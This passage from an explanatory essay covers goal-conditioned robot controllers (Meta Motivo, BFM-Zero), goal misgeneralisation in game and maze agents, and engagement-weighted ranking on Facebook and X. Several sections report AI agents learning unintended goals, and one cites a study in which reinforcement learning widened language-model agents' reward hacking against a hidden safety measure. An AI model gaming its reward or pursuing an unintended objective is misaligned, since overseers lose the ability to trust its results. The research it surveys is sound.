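The scores may also exaggerate how far Meta Motivo falls short of the specialists. Fifty people compared video clips of the smaller Meta Motivo model with clips of the specialists. On the reward tasks, they judged the two about equally successful, but rated Meta Motivo's movements more human-like in 83% of cases, against 4% for the specialists. A reward for moving forward doesn't specify how to move, so a specialist may earn more of it by moving awkwardly. The recordings give Meta Motivo some of the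 information about style that the reward leaves out.

Meta Motivo struggles with tasks on the ground, which are unlike most of the recordings, and it sometimes falls or stands up unnaturally. It receives information only about its own body, so it can't find its way around a room or handle objects.

### BFM-Zero

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a real robot, the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints. They still trained the controller in simulation, running 1,024 copies of the robot at once. They used about 2.4 hours of recorded human movement, much less than Meta Motivo used, and adapted it to the robot's proportions. To prepare the controller for differences between the simulator and the real world, they varied the robot's weight and the floor's friction, pushed the robot and added noise to its sensors.

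They also added penalties for straining a joint to its limit, slipping, and letting parts of the body touch each other. Without these penalties, scores in simulation changed little and sometimes seemed to improve, but the real robot was highly unstable.

The team wrote 24 reward functions for standing, walking, turning, sitting, crouching and raising the arms, and for combinations of these. Each gives at most 1 point per step over 500 steps. In simulation, BFM-Zero averaged 221.9 points under varied physics and 207.3 in a second simulator. An idealised version, with fixed physics and complete information about the robot's body, scored 299.3. Li and colleagues did not compare BFM-Zero with agents trained for a single reward, so the results don't show how much performance it gave up to accept different rewards. Their main outside comparison was with GMT, a controller that only copies movements.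 BFM-Zero's errors were about half as large, partly because GMT cannot get up from the ground.

The team tested rewards on the real robot by watching what it did. It walked in the direction and at the speed they specified, and raised its wrists or lowered its hips to the requested height. When they added a reward for walking backwards to one for raising the arms, it did both. This is possible because the vector z for a sum of two rewards is the sum of their vectors. The team measured performance more precisely when the robot copied movements. Its average error on six movements was 1.14, compared with 0.80 in simulation.

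Both the reward formula and the sample of states determine z, because z is an average over those states. With different samples, the same reward for raising the arms produced several different postures. In simulation, a reward for standing still usually worked, but a few attempts scored very badly. In a separate test, states sampled from the recordings worked better for walking, while states sampled from the robot's own practice worked better for turning and crouching. The user therefore has to choose a suitable sample as well as a reward.

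A user can also skip the averaging and search for a good z by trial and error. Li and colleagues attached a 4 kg weight to the robot's torso and commanded it to stand on one leg. With the original z, it lost its balance and hit something within five seconds. With a better z found by search, it balanced for more than 15 seconds, with no change to the network's weights.

### A change of world

These controllers adapt to new goals much more readily than to changes in how their environment works. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used a grid of coloured cells in which they could change the rewards or shuffle the cells so that each had new neighbours. Behavioural foundation models adapted to new rewards when the layout stayed fixed, even though they had trained without rewards. Their performance collapsed when they were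 trained on several layouts.

The researchers then built on BFM-Zero to control a simulated G1 in varying wind and gravity. A model trained across the full range of conditions copied movements less accurately than one trained without these variations (an error of 132.7 against 117.2). The first model had no way to detect the current conditions, so it learned a compromise between them. Adding a network that estimates the conditions from recent experience reduced its error to 121.5. In conditions outside the training range, the model with the extra network had the lowest error, 145.9, and the model trained without variations had the highest, 194.7.

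The successor measure, M, explains the asymmetry. A user can change the reward without changing M, but a stronger wind changes where each action takes the robot, so every prediction in M may be wrong.

Even in an unchanged world, the training data limits how accurate the predictions can be. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, removed every leftward move from the training data and asked a forward-backward agent to reach two places. The agent overestimated the value of the missing moves and reached neither place. A modified version that assigned lower values to actions missing from the data reached both.

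### What a short vector leaves out

A short vector can't record every detail of a reward. Return to the three squares, and suppose that B(x) is a single number: 1 for square A, 0 for square B and −1 for square C. The rewards 2, −1 and 1 then give

z = (2 × 1 + (−1) × 0 + 1 × (−1)) / 3 = 1/3.

A positive z sends the robot left, which is correct. The opposite rewards give a z of −1/3 and send the robot right, where it earns a total of 0, although it could have earned 2 by staying put. A reward for square B alone gives a z of 0, the same as no reward. In this model, z depends only on how much a reward favours A over C.

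BFM-Zero's vector has 256 numbers and loses much less. Li and colleagues also trained versions with vectors of different lengths. The average score on the reward tasks rose from 214 with 32 numbers to 307 with 512, then fell to 252 with 1,024. The 1,024-number version did badly at some kinds of walking, but when the team searched for a better z on selected tasks, that version matched or beat the versions with 32 and 256. It was able to walk well, but the averaging formula had not produced the right vector.

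In *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, Ollivier (2025) analyzes mathematically, without experiments, what a short vector should record when nobody knows which rewards users will choose. A designer can assume a probability distribution over future rewards and train the controller to do as well as possible on average. The most neutral distribution appears to be white noise, which gives every state a random reward unrelated to the rewards of other states.

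This resembles the assumption in Wolpert and Macready's theorem that every function is equally likely, under which no search method beats another on average. Training can still help, because the controller receives information about the reward at the start, while a search method has to discover the scores as it goes. The world also has regularities that the controller can learn, such as which states it can reach from which others. Ollivier proves that an algorithm can train for white-noise rewards without generating any.

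When z is short, many different rewards produce the same z, so the controller gets the same input for all of them. Ollivier shows that its best policy is then the optimal policy for the average of those rewards. In the three-square example with white noise, the rewards that give a z of 1/3 average to a positive reward on A, nothing on B and an equal negative reward on C. The robot should therefore go left, even though staying on B would be better for some of those rewards.

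He then works out the best B(x) when it is a single number for each state, in a world where the agent can reach any state and stay there, with a discount close to 1. This B(x) is positive at one state, negative at another and zero everywhere else, so the controller goes to whichever of those two states has the better reward, regardless of the rewards elsewhere. Training produces this result through a feedback loop. When z is positive, the policy visits the states where B(x) is already high, and training raises B(x) there, and when z is negative, the policy visits the states where B(x) is already low, and training lowers it.

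Suppose there are 100 states, each with a reward drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of the 100 rewards averages about 2.5, but the better of two averages only 0.56. A longer vector would let the controller consider more states. The problem remains if nearby states have similar rewards. That mainly affects which two states the controller compares, since two distant states provide more information than two neighbouring ones.

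Ollivier suggests mixing white noise with other kinds of reward, such as a reward for reaching one randomly chosen state, but says it is unclear how much this would help. Single-state rewards require B(x) to distinguish every state from the others. The forward-backward method makes no explicit assumption about future rewards, because it is designed to predict which states many policies will visit. He points out that there is therefore no reason for it to be the best method for any particular distribution of rewards.

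His analysis also assumes that the user knows the exact reward when the robot starts. The resulting policy sends the robot straight to wherever the estimated reward is highest and keeps it there if possible. It doesn't hedge against the possibility that z leaves out something important, or gather more information about what the user wants.

### Writing the reward

Someone still has to express the goal as a formula. To make the G1 raise its arms, Li and colleagues wrote a reward that depends on the height of its wrists and on standing steadily. That reward leaves many postures open, which is one reason it produced several. Grigsby and colleagues note that reward functions are hard to design on a large scale, and that an imperfect proxy can fail once a system optimises it strongly. They also doubt that designers can anticipate every objective. Zero-shot methods help with that last problem because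 nobody has to write all the rewards before training. Users are still just as likely to write a bad reward, but they can see the result within seconds and try another.

Human recordings fill in some of the gaps, usually helpfully, but they suit some goals better than others. A reward for walking forwards fits the recordings well. If a user wants a fast but ungainly way of crossing a room, the human-likeness bonus will have discouraged it during training. The user can't remove this preference by choosing a different z, because the bonus has shaped the policy for every z. BFM-Zero's penalties for strained joints and slipping feet are permanent in the same way. Its designers had good reasons for choosing them, but they are part of what the robot pursues, even though the user's reward doesn't include them.

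### A dial with a fixed range

Garfinkel's account fits the training of these controllers well, because the same updates that teach the network to balance and walk also teach it to pursue the rewards that different vectors represent.

But the result differs from the agents he describes, because training doesn't fix a single task goal. A user can make the robot walk or crouch by changing z, without changing any of the network's weights. On the behavioural view of goals, the robot's goal changes with z. The controller can also be described accurately as having a single fixed goal, to earn whatever reward z stands for, but that description doesn't help anyone predict whether the robot will walk or crouch.

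So a developer can build a skilled controller first and choose its task afterwards, which is a large part of the process orthogonality claim. But the two are only partly independent, because training determines which tasks the controller does well. The designers chose the world, the recordings, the permanent penalties and the length of the vector, and each choice favoured some rewards over others. Ollivier's result suggests that they couldn't have avoided this by training for all rewards equally. With a short vector, even training on white-noise rewards produces a controller that ignores most of what a user might ask for.

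A separate input also doesn't guarantee that the controller will pursue the goal it receives. In unfamiliar conditions, the network might respond to the goal vector by doing something else, much as some game agents have pursued goals their designers didn't intend. But when the robot misbehaves, a user can inspect and change the goal input, which an agent trained for one reward doesn't have.

The input also has a fixed range, like a thermostat's dial. Meta Motivo accepts any reward that depends on the position and movement of its own body. A user can't write a reward for fetching a cup, because none of the 358 numbers the controller receives represents the cup's position.

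## Game agents that learned a different goal from the one rewarded

An agent trained for a single reward has no goal input to inspect, so people have to infer its goal from its behaviour. This can mislead them, because two different goals may produce the same behaviour on every level the agent has practised. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that had learned the wrong goal.

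### CoinRun

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test whether agents can cope with unfamiliar levels. A program generates as many levels as needed. Agents are rewarded only for reaching the coin, which is at the far right by default.

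Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network on 100,000 of these levels, with a reward of 10 for the coin. Then they moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent avoided obstacles as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level, which earned no reward.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The gap is too large to be chance with so many levels, but the trained agent may simply have been better at staying alive. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues instead compared how often their agent missed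 the coin with how often a character would miss an invisible one. Their agent missed less often, so the coin may have had some influence on it.

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each training level, which was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere.

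### Two goals with the same score

Four made-up levels show why the reward did not settle the goal:

| Level | Where the coin is | Reward for seeking the coin | Reward for running to the right-hand end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | At the right-hand end, past a pit | 10 | 10 |
| 2 (training) | At the right-hand end, past two monsters | 10 | 10 |
| 3 (test) | Halfway along, in a tunnel on the only route | 10 | 10 |
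| 4 (test) | Halfway along, on a ledge above the route | 10 | 0 |

Both goals earn the same reward on levels 1 and 2, and a million more levels like these would not distinguish between them. Level 3 would not either, even though the coin has moved. Levels like it help explain the crude program's 55.50%. Only level 4 favors pursuing the coin during training.

AlphaEvolve's loopholes came from faulty evaluators. In CoinRun the reward was correct, but the agent learned the wrong goal and scored badly once the coin moved. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses CoinRun to make this distinction and adds that a system could have both faults at once.

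The CoinRun agent's goal of going right didn't hurt its performance in training, so the developers had to move the coin to discover the goal. This also weakens the hope, based on Garfinkel's account, that a bad goal will show up early by hurting performance in training.

When two goals would earn the same reward in training, the network's design and the training algorithm influence which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour goals that depend on simpler features or bring reward more often, but the outcome is hard to predict in detail. They trained one agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests it relied more on colour than on shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brown and Young trained similar networks on different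 objects and found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

An agent can also learn an instrumental goal in place of the rewarded one. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display.

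### Inside a maze-solving network

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of these networks, which was trained with the cheese placed at random within the top-right 5 × 5 squares.

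Mini and colleagues first tested the network on about 5,000 new mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner divided at some point. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. It was less likely to do so when the cheese was many steps away, as one would expect if it were weighing two destinations. But the straight-line distance to the cheese also seemed to matter, even when the number of steps was the same. A good planner would ignore that distance, since the mouse can't walk through walls. They concluded that the network had at least two goals, and that the sight of nearby cheese helped activate one of them.

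The network processes a picture of the maze in stages to produce a probability for each move. About halfway through, it produces 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers (32,768 in total). The network recalculates these numbers, called activations, for each picture, while its weights stay fixed after training. Mini and colleagues noticed that 11 of the grids had high values near the cheese's position.

To check whether the network used these grids, they replaced the grids' values with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the mouse's most likely move where the paths divided changed in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. The grids therefore influence behaviour mainly through the cheese's position, though not entirely.

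Next, the researchers set a single activation in one grid to a large positive value. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner, and it could not send the mouse to every part of the maze. For each square, the researchers calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the direct route there. In 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 with one grid edited and 0.695 with all 11 edited. These figures are per move, so the chance of following a whole route is much lower. Ten moves with a probability of 0.695 each have less than a 3% chance of all happening in a row, although the mouse may still arrive after a detour. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways that the researchers had not found.

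Mini and colleagues describe the network's goals as redundant and distributed, which is different from a separate objective function that a programmer could replace. The 11 grids may not contain a goal at all, since they record where the cheese is, and a different part of the network may be responsible for going there. In a related experiment, the researchers calculated how the activations changed when they added cheese to a maze, and subtracted that change while the mouse was moving. The mouse then largely ignored the cheese, usually behaving just as it did in a maze without any. This edit probably changed what the network detected rather than its goal, much as a hot mug beside a thermostat's sensor turns off the heating without changing the set point.

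The researchers came closer to changing a goal with a similar edit for the top-right corner. Adding this edit made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. Retraining the network with the cheese in more places would be a better way to make the mouse seek cheese reliably.

### Goal or habit

A sceptic can describe these results without mentioning goals. On this view, the CoinRun agent moves right and jumps when something is in the way because training rewarded that habit, and calling it the "goal" of reaching the right-hand end adds nothing. The usual reply is that the agent still finds its way round obstacles in levels it has never seen. That rules out a memorised sequence of moves, but not a general rule such as "jump at pits, otherwise go right".

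A better test makes the agent move away from its supposed goal in order to reach it. CoinRun levels run from left to right, so they seldom require this. In a maze, a mouse that always went up or right when it could would soon get stuck in a dead end. Langosco and colleagues' mouse reached the corner through unfamiliar mazes, which is easier to explain if the corner is its goal. The edits to the cheese grids are also evidence against a fixed habit, since a habit would not take the mouse to whatever position the researchers wrote into the network.

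Langosco and colleagues also tried to make the distinction formal. They compared two explanations of an observed path τ:

P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) P(R), summed over possible goals R

P(τ | device) = Σ P(τ | d) P(d), summed over possible rules d

A rule here picks each move according to what is directly ahead. If a path is more probable under the formula for agents than under the one for rules, and still earns little reward, it counts as goal misgeneralisation. The researchers tested this on scripted paths on a 20 × 20 grid. For paths that always led to the old goal position from new starting points, the probability of "agent" was 0.9999. For paths that wandered at random until they met a familiar route, it was 0.067. The method works on clear cases, but it takes far too much computation to apply to CoinRun, and its result depends on which goals and rules the researchers include.

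Some tests show which goal an agent has only if we assume it has one. In CoinRun, the network learned both to choose moves and to predict future reward. Its predictions were highest beside the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. If the agent's goal had been to reach the wall, it should have stopped there, but it kept moving right all 114 times. It would have done the same if it merely had a habit of moving right.

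Consistent choices are another sign of a goal. Brown and Young offered each of their agents pairs of objects that had never appeared together in training. They scored every object using three-quarters of an agent's choices, then used the scores to predict which object it would choose more often in each remaining pair. They were right 89.73% of the time, although nothing in training had rewarded consistency. Because such predictions are useful, McCarthy's standard justifies saying that an agent has goals, even if its network contains only attractions to colours and shapes.

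The mazes are better evidence of a goal than CoinRun is, and the mouse pursuing pictures of keys looks more like habit than either. The difference matters to developers because an agent with a rigid habit will probably get stuck in unfamiliar conditions, whereas one with a misgeneralised goal can use all its skill to reach an outcome nobody wanted.

### How earlier training shapes later goals

These early experiments mostly trained an agent on one task. Modern AI systems go through several stages of training, so Brown and Young studied 298 small maze agents, many of which had trained on one object and then another. After the second stage, these agents were still somewhat drawn to features of the first object. If both objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the second object's new feature.

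They explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Suppose that all features start at zero and are equally easy to learn, and that training raises the values of the rewarded object's features equally until the object is worth 4. Training on a red cross gives 2 to red and 2 to cross. If the agent then trains on a red ring, red already supplies 2 of the 4, so red and ring gain only 1 each. A red ring is now worth 3 + 1 = 4, but a red cross is worth 3 + 2 = 5. In a maze with both, the model gives odds of e⁵⁻⁴ to 1 in favour of the cross, so the agent would choose its old goal about 73% of the time.

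In the full model, some features can be easier to learn than others. Brown and Young fitted it to agents trained on one object, and it then predicted the choices of agents trained on two objects more accurately than the other models they tried. But a version that ignored the order of training did nearly as well, so order seems to matter less than the example suggests. Brown and Young used only one type of network and trained each agent once.

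### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to include more training levels like level 4 in the table, but a developer may not know which levels those are, and they may be too rare to change what the agent learns. If 1% of levels are like level 4, an agent that always runs right still averages 9.9 out of 10, and training may never improve on that score. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) found that in two of its three maze games, agents trained on randomly chosen levels pursued the wrong goal until the right goal required different behavior in about 10% of levels.

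They therefore had a program choose levels with high regret, which is the best possible reward on a level minus the agent's reward. For the agent that runs right, regret is 10 on level 4 and 0 on the others, so the program would keep choosing levels like level 4 until the agent learned to seek the coin. In theory, a perfect version of this method prevents goal misgeneralisation on any level the program can choose.

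In practice the method usually helped. The best version worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals, but it used an exact calculation of the best possible reward, which is rarely available. When it used an estimate instead, it did worse than random selection in the game of keys and chests. The method also needs a reward that is correct in unusual situations, and it can't help if the program can't find or create a level that separates the goals.

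Armstrong and colleagues let their agent collect images from 50 test levels without any reward. A proprietary algorithm then produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end, and a person could choose between them by looking at a pair of images. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The method needed only one human decision, but the researchers were testing their own company's product on a single game.

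There is less evidence from larger agents. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built language models with several ready-made patterns of behaviour and found that reinforcement learning selected whichever pattern scored best in training, regardless of what that pattern did elsewhere. They warn that natural failures may look different. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning widened the gap between the reward that agents could observe and a hidden measure of safety. The observable reward was wrong from the start, so more varied levels would not necessarily correct it.

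Editing activations may also be less effective in larger networks. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, as it moved through grid worlds. The model handled irrelevant changes well, but objects that only looked like goals influenced its route. The researchers found internal patterns that matched its behaviour, but simple edits to those patterns did not reliably change what it did.

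Developers can check an agent's intermediate steps as well as its final result. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, the evidence for such checks comes mainly from mathematical reasoning and does not show that they can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. The CoinRun agent might well have passed such a check for most of a level, because each jump that helps it reach the coin also helps it reach the wall.

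## Social media feeds ranked by weighted engagement

A social media company writes its feed's goal as a list of numerical weights, so its staff don't have to infer the goal from the feed's behaviour, as researchers had to with the CoinRun agent. It is less clear whether those weights reflect anything that users or the company want. Facebook and Twitter (now X) have both revised their weights repeatedly while millions of people were using the feeds and adapting to them.

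### Predictions and weights

When someone opens the app, the feed software gathers a few thousand posts and has to put them in order. A neural network estimates the chance that this person will like each post, reply to it, share it and so on. It learned to do this from records of what users did with earlier posts. The software multiplies each chance by a number, called a weight, and adds up the results:

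score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is the predicted chance of one action, and each w is the weight of that action. Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top. A trained network predicts the chances, but staff choose the weights. These are separate from the adjustable numbers inside the network, which are also called weights.

Suppose post A, a photo of a friend's dog, has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply. Post B, a jibe about politics, has a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.03 chance of a reply.

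| Weight of a like | Weight of a reply | Score of A | Score of B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.07 | A |
| 1 | 15 | 0.25 | 0.49 | B |

The predictions are the same in both rows. B overtakes A once a reply counts for more than three likes.

The robot controllers used much the same arithmetic when they multiplied predicted visits by rewards. Here too, a company can switch to a new goal almost immediately, without any new training. But staff can reward only what the network predicts. To give weight to whether a user will be glad next week to have seen a post, they would first have to find a way to measure that and train a network to predict it.

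### Facebook's points for comments

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", chiefly conversations between friends and family. He said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. Facebook cited research suggesting that talking to friends online was better for people than passive scrolling.

The Wall Street Journal reported the numbers in 2021, using internal documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former employee. A like counted for one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare for five, and a substantial comment for 30. At 30 points per reply, post B would outrank post A by 0.94 to 0.40. The documents also showed a commercial motive, since comments and original posts had been declining.

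Arguments produce a lot of comments, and Facebook's own researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage because it spread further after the 2018 ranking change. Staff at one Polish party told the researchers that, by their own estimate, its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative. Other events in Polish politics may also have contributed to that shift. Facebook replied that any ranking system risks promoting some objectionable posts, and that divisions in society long predate its feed.

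The Washington Post used the same documents to trace the weights of the emoji reactions. In 2017 every reaction, including the angry face, counted for five likes. Facebook reduced the angry face to four in 2018 and all reactions to one and a half in early 2020. That September it set the angry face to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence but were as active as before, so giving weight to the angry face had apparently not increased activity.

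### Twitter's weights and X's

Twitter published much of its ranking code in March 2023. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an outside reading of the code, gives a like a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 13.5. NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* counts a reply as 27 reposts, twice the value in the first reading. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* mentions that Twitter changed the list of weights once soon after releasing it, which may explain the difference. Twitter did not release its data or the trained networks, so outsiders knew the weights but could not calculate a real post's score.

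In January 2026 Musk promised to publish the code of X's new system and repeat this every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The first release left out the working weights. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun called the code "redacted" and said it gave only a pretence of transparency. Musk defended the release by saying that the algorithm was "dumb" but people could at least watch X struggle to improve it.

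X released the weights on 13 August 2026. The table below compares some of the weights that Antipov (2026) lists in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* with the 2023 figures. The two negative 2023 weights come from Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*.

| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
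| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Copying the post's link | not listed | 20 |
| "Not interested" or similar | −74 | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The columns are only roughly comparable, because different networks made the predictions.

The formula uses the chance that this particular viewer will report a post, not the number of reports the post has received. On average, that chance is less than a thousandth of the chance of a like, so the weight for a report has to be large to have any effect. Some readers divided the weight for a report, 234, by the weight for a like, 0.5, and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers added a note the next day to correct them. With X's weights, post A scores 0.10 and post B scores 0.17. If B also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a report, its score would fall by 0.234, to below zero.

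*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outsider's AI-assisted reading of the August code, describes several adjustments that X makes after computing the weighted sum. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5% and the third 43.75%, with a minimum of 25%. X occasionally lifts a post by a little-known author to around 15th place, then rearranges the list to spread out similar posts. These rules serve aims that the predicted actions don't cover, such as variety and a chance for newcomers, so X's goal is the weighted sum plus a set of exceptions.

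Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X's code release omits the software that uses Grok, a language model from Musk's company xAI, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. X says it withheld this code because spammers could use it to get around the checks.

### A bonus for friends' posts

In July 2026 X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced a small change to boost posts from users' mutuals. He explained that data on which users follow each other "was missing from the algo" (Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*). People had been seeing fewer replies from their friends and more from strangers, and Bier said the reply section felt "like a battleground".

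The August code shows how the fix works. If two users follow each other, the weight of a reply to one's original post rises from 5 to 20 when the software ranks it for the other. Suppose that post A is by such a friend and post B is by a stranger. A's score rises to

0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.25,

while B's falls to 0.75 × 0.17, or about 0.13. The dog is now back on top, although the network still thinks the jibe is three times as likely to get a reply. A friend's post that nobody is likely to answer gains almost nothing, so X has given extra weight to conversation between friends rather than to friendship.

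Bier later called this change a "15x boost", but the published code adds 15 to a weight of 5, making it four times as large. He may have been speaking loosely, or X may have been running different code from what it released.

### Do feeds pursue their scores?

A feed pursues its score in a simple sense, because the software calculates a number for each post and puts the highest first. X's published code is good evidence of this, but outsiders can't confirm that X runs it, as readers pointed out in the comments on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. They had some reason to be suspicious, because in February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter's engineers had multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000 after one post got fewer views than one of President Biden's.

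Randomised experiments provide evidence that doesn't depend on the code. In the largest, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta around the 2020 US election. For three months, they gave a random sample of consenting users a chronological feed and compared them with users who kept the ordinary ranking. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms and liked fewer posts.

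Germain Gauthier and colleagues ran a similar experiment on X in 2023, without the company's help, and published it in *Nature* in 2026. They assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the ranked feed became more active. The two experiments show that ranking by predicted engagement increases engagement, which is strong evidence that feeds pursue their scores.

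### Is engagement a good proxy?

Defenders of engagement ranking say that people's behavior is a better guide to what they want than their words, since people who claim to want serious news may never open it. Critics object that someone may reply to a post because it is infuriating, and a ranking formula counts that reply the same as a friendly one.

Smitha Milli and colleagues tested Twitter's engagement-ranked feed in February 2023, shortly before the company published its ranking weights. They collected the top ten posts from each of about 800 users' ranked feeds, along with the ten latest posts from accounts each person followed. Without being told which set each post came from, the users rated how much they wanted to see posts like it. They rated the ranked posts slightly higher overall, which supports the case for ranking by engagement, but they did not prefer the political posts the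 algorithm picked. Of those political posts, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological set, and 46% were hostile to the other side, compared with 38%.

The researchers then reordered the posts by the users' own ratings. This reduced the anger and hostility, but stated preferences are also a proxy, and ranking by them may have shown people more of what their own side thinks.

In a study published in August 2026, Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues looked for the source of the mismatch. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), 715 American users of X installed a browser extension in September and October 2024 that recorded their feeds. They also filled in a questionnaire about 19 values, such as tolerance and hedonism. Posts from accounts they followed tended to fit their values, but the algorithm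 was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with those values.

Users mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but often replied to posts that didn't. Replies were only 6.8% of interactions, but the feeds seemed to respond disproportionately to them. The paper describes a loop in which a user argues with a post, and the system then predicts more replies to similar posts and shows the user more of them. The effect was stronger for Democrats. Epstein said this might be because X has more right-wing content, or because Democrats are more willing to argue with what they dislike.

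The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch. Bier, who had left his post at X by then, offered some support for that explanation. He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger, and that "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". He added that this was no longer true, because the bonus for friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. X has published no data that would let anyone check this.

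In Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Bernstein argues that platforms should take people's values as seriously as their engagement. His team built a browser extension that reorders feeds by the user's stated values. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds built this way could become echo chambers, which he called "a very scary and dark reality".

Engagement is generally a fairly good proxy for what users want to see, but a poor one for political posts. The evidence that replies and angry reactions distort the ranking is stronger than the evidence against engagement as a whole. Part of that evidence is that Facebook removed the angry reaction from its formula and X changed its reply weights to reduce posts from angry strangers in people's feeds.

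### Do feeds change their users?

A feed's ranking could be a poor proxy for what its users want without changing their opinions. The chronological feeds in the Meta experiment contained more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources than the ranked feeds, though fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. After three months, the researchers found no significant effect on users' polarisation, political knowledge or other main attitudes. In a companion experiment, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third for some 23,000 Facebook users, also with no measurable effect on their attitudes.

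Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, overstated the results when he said they added to evidence that the company's platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. A three-month change can't undo years of using Facebook, and the participants' friends still had ranked feeds. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Facebook had emergency measures against misinformation in place for part of the experiment, so the feed used for comparison was not the usual one.

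Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues got a different result on X in 2024 by changing the position of one kind of post. Their 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed before it appeared. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic measures. For ten days during the presidential campaign, the extension moved these posts down for some people and up for others. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds kept their original order.

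The researchers asked people how warmly they felt towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw fewer hostile posts became about two points warmer, and those who saw more became about two points colder. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. The researchers compare this effect to about three years of the average change in American attitudes. Two points is a small shift for any one person, and the experiment did not establish how long the shift would last.

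Gauthier and colleagues found a more lasting change. The ranked feed promoted conservative posts and demoted news organisations. People who switched to it moved towards conservative positions on some questions, including the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine, but their party loyalty and feelings about the other party did not shift. Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect. People had followed conservative activists the algorithm showed them, and they kept following those activists after the ranking was switched off. This may help explain Meta's null results, since those experiments also switched the ranking off for people who had used it for years.

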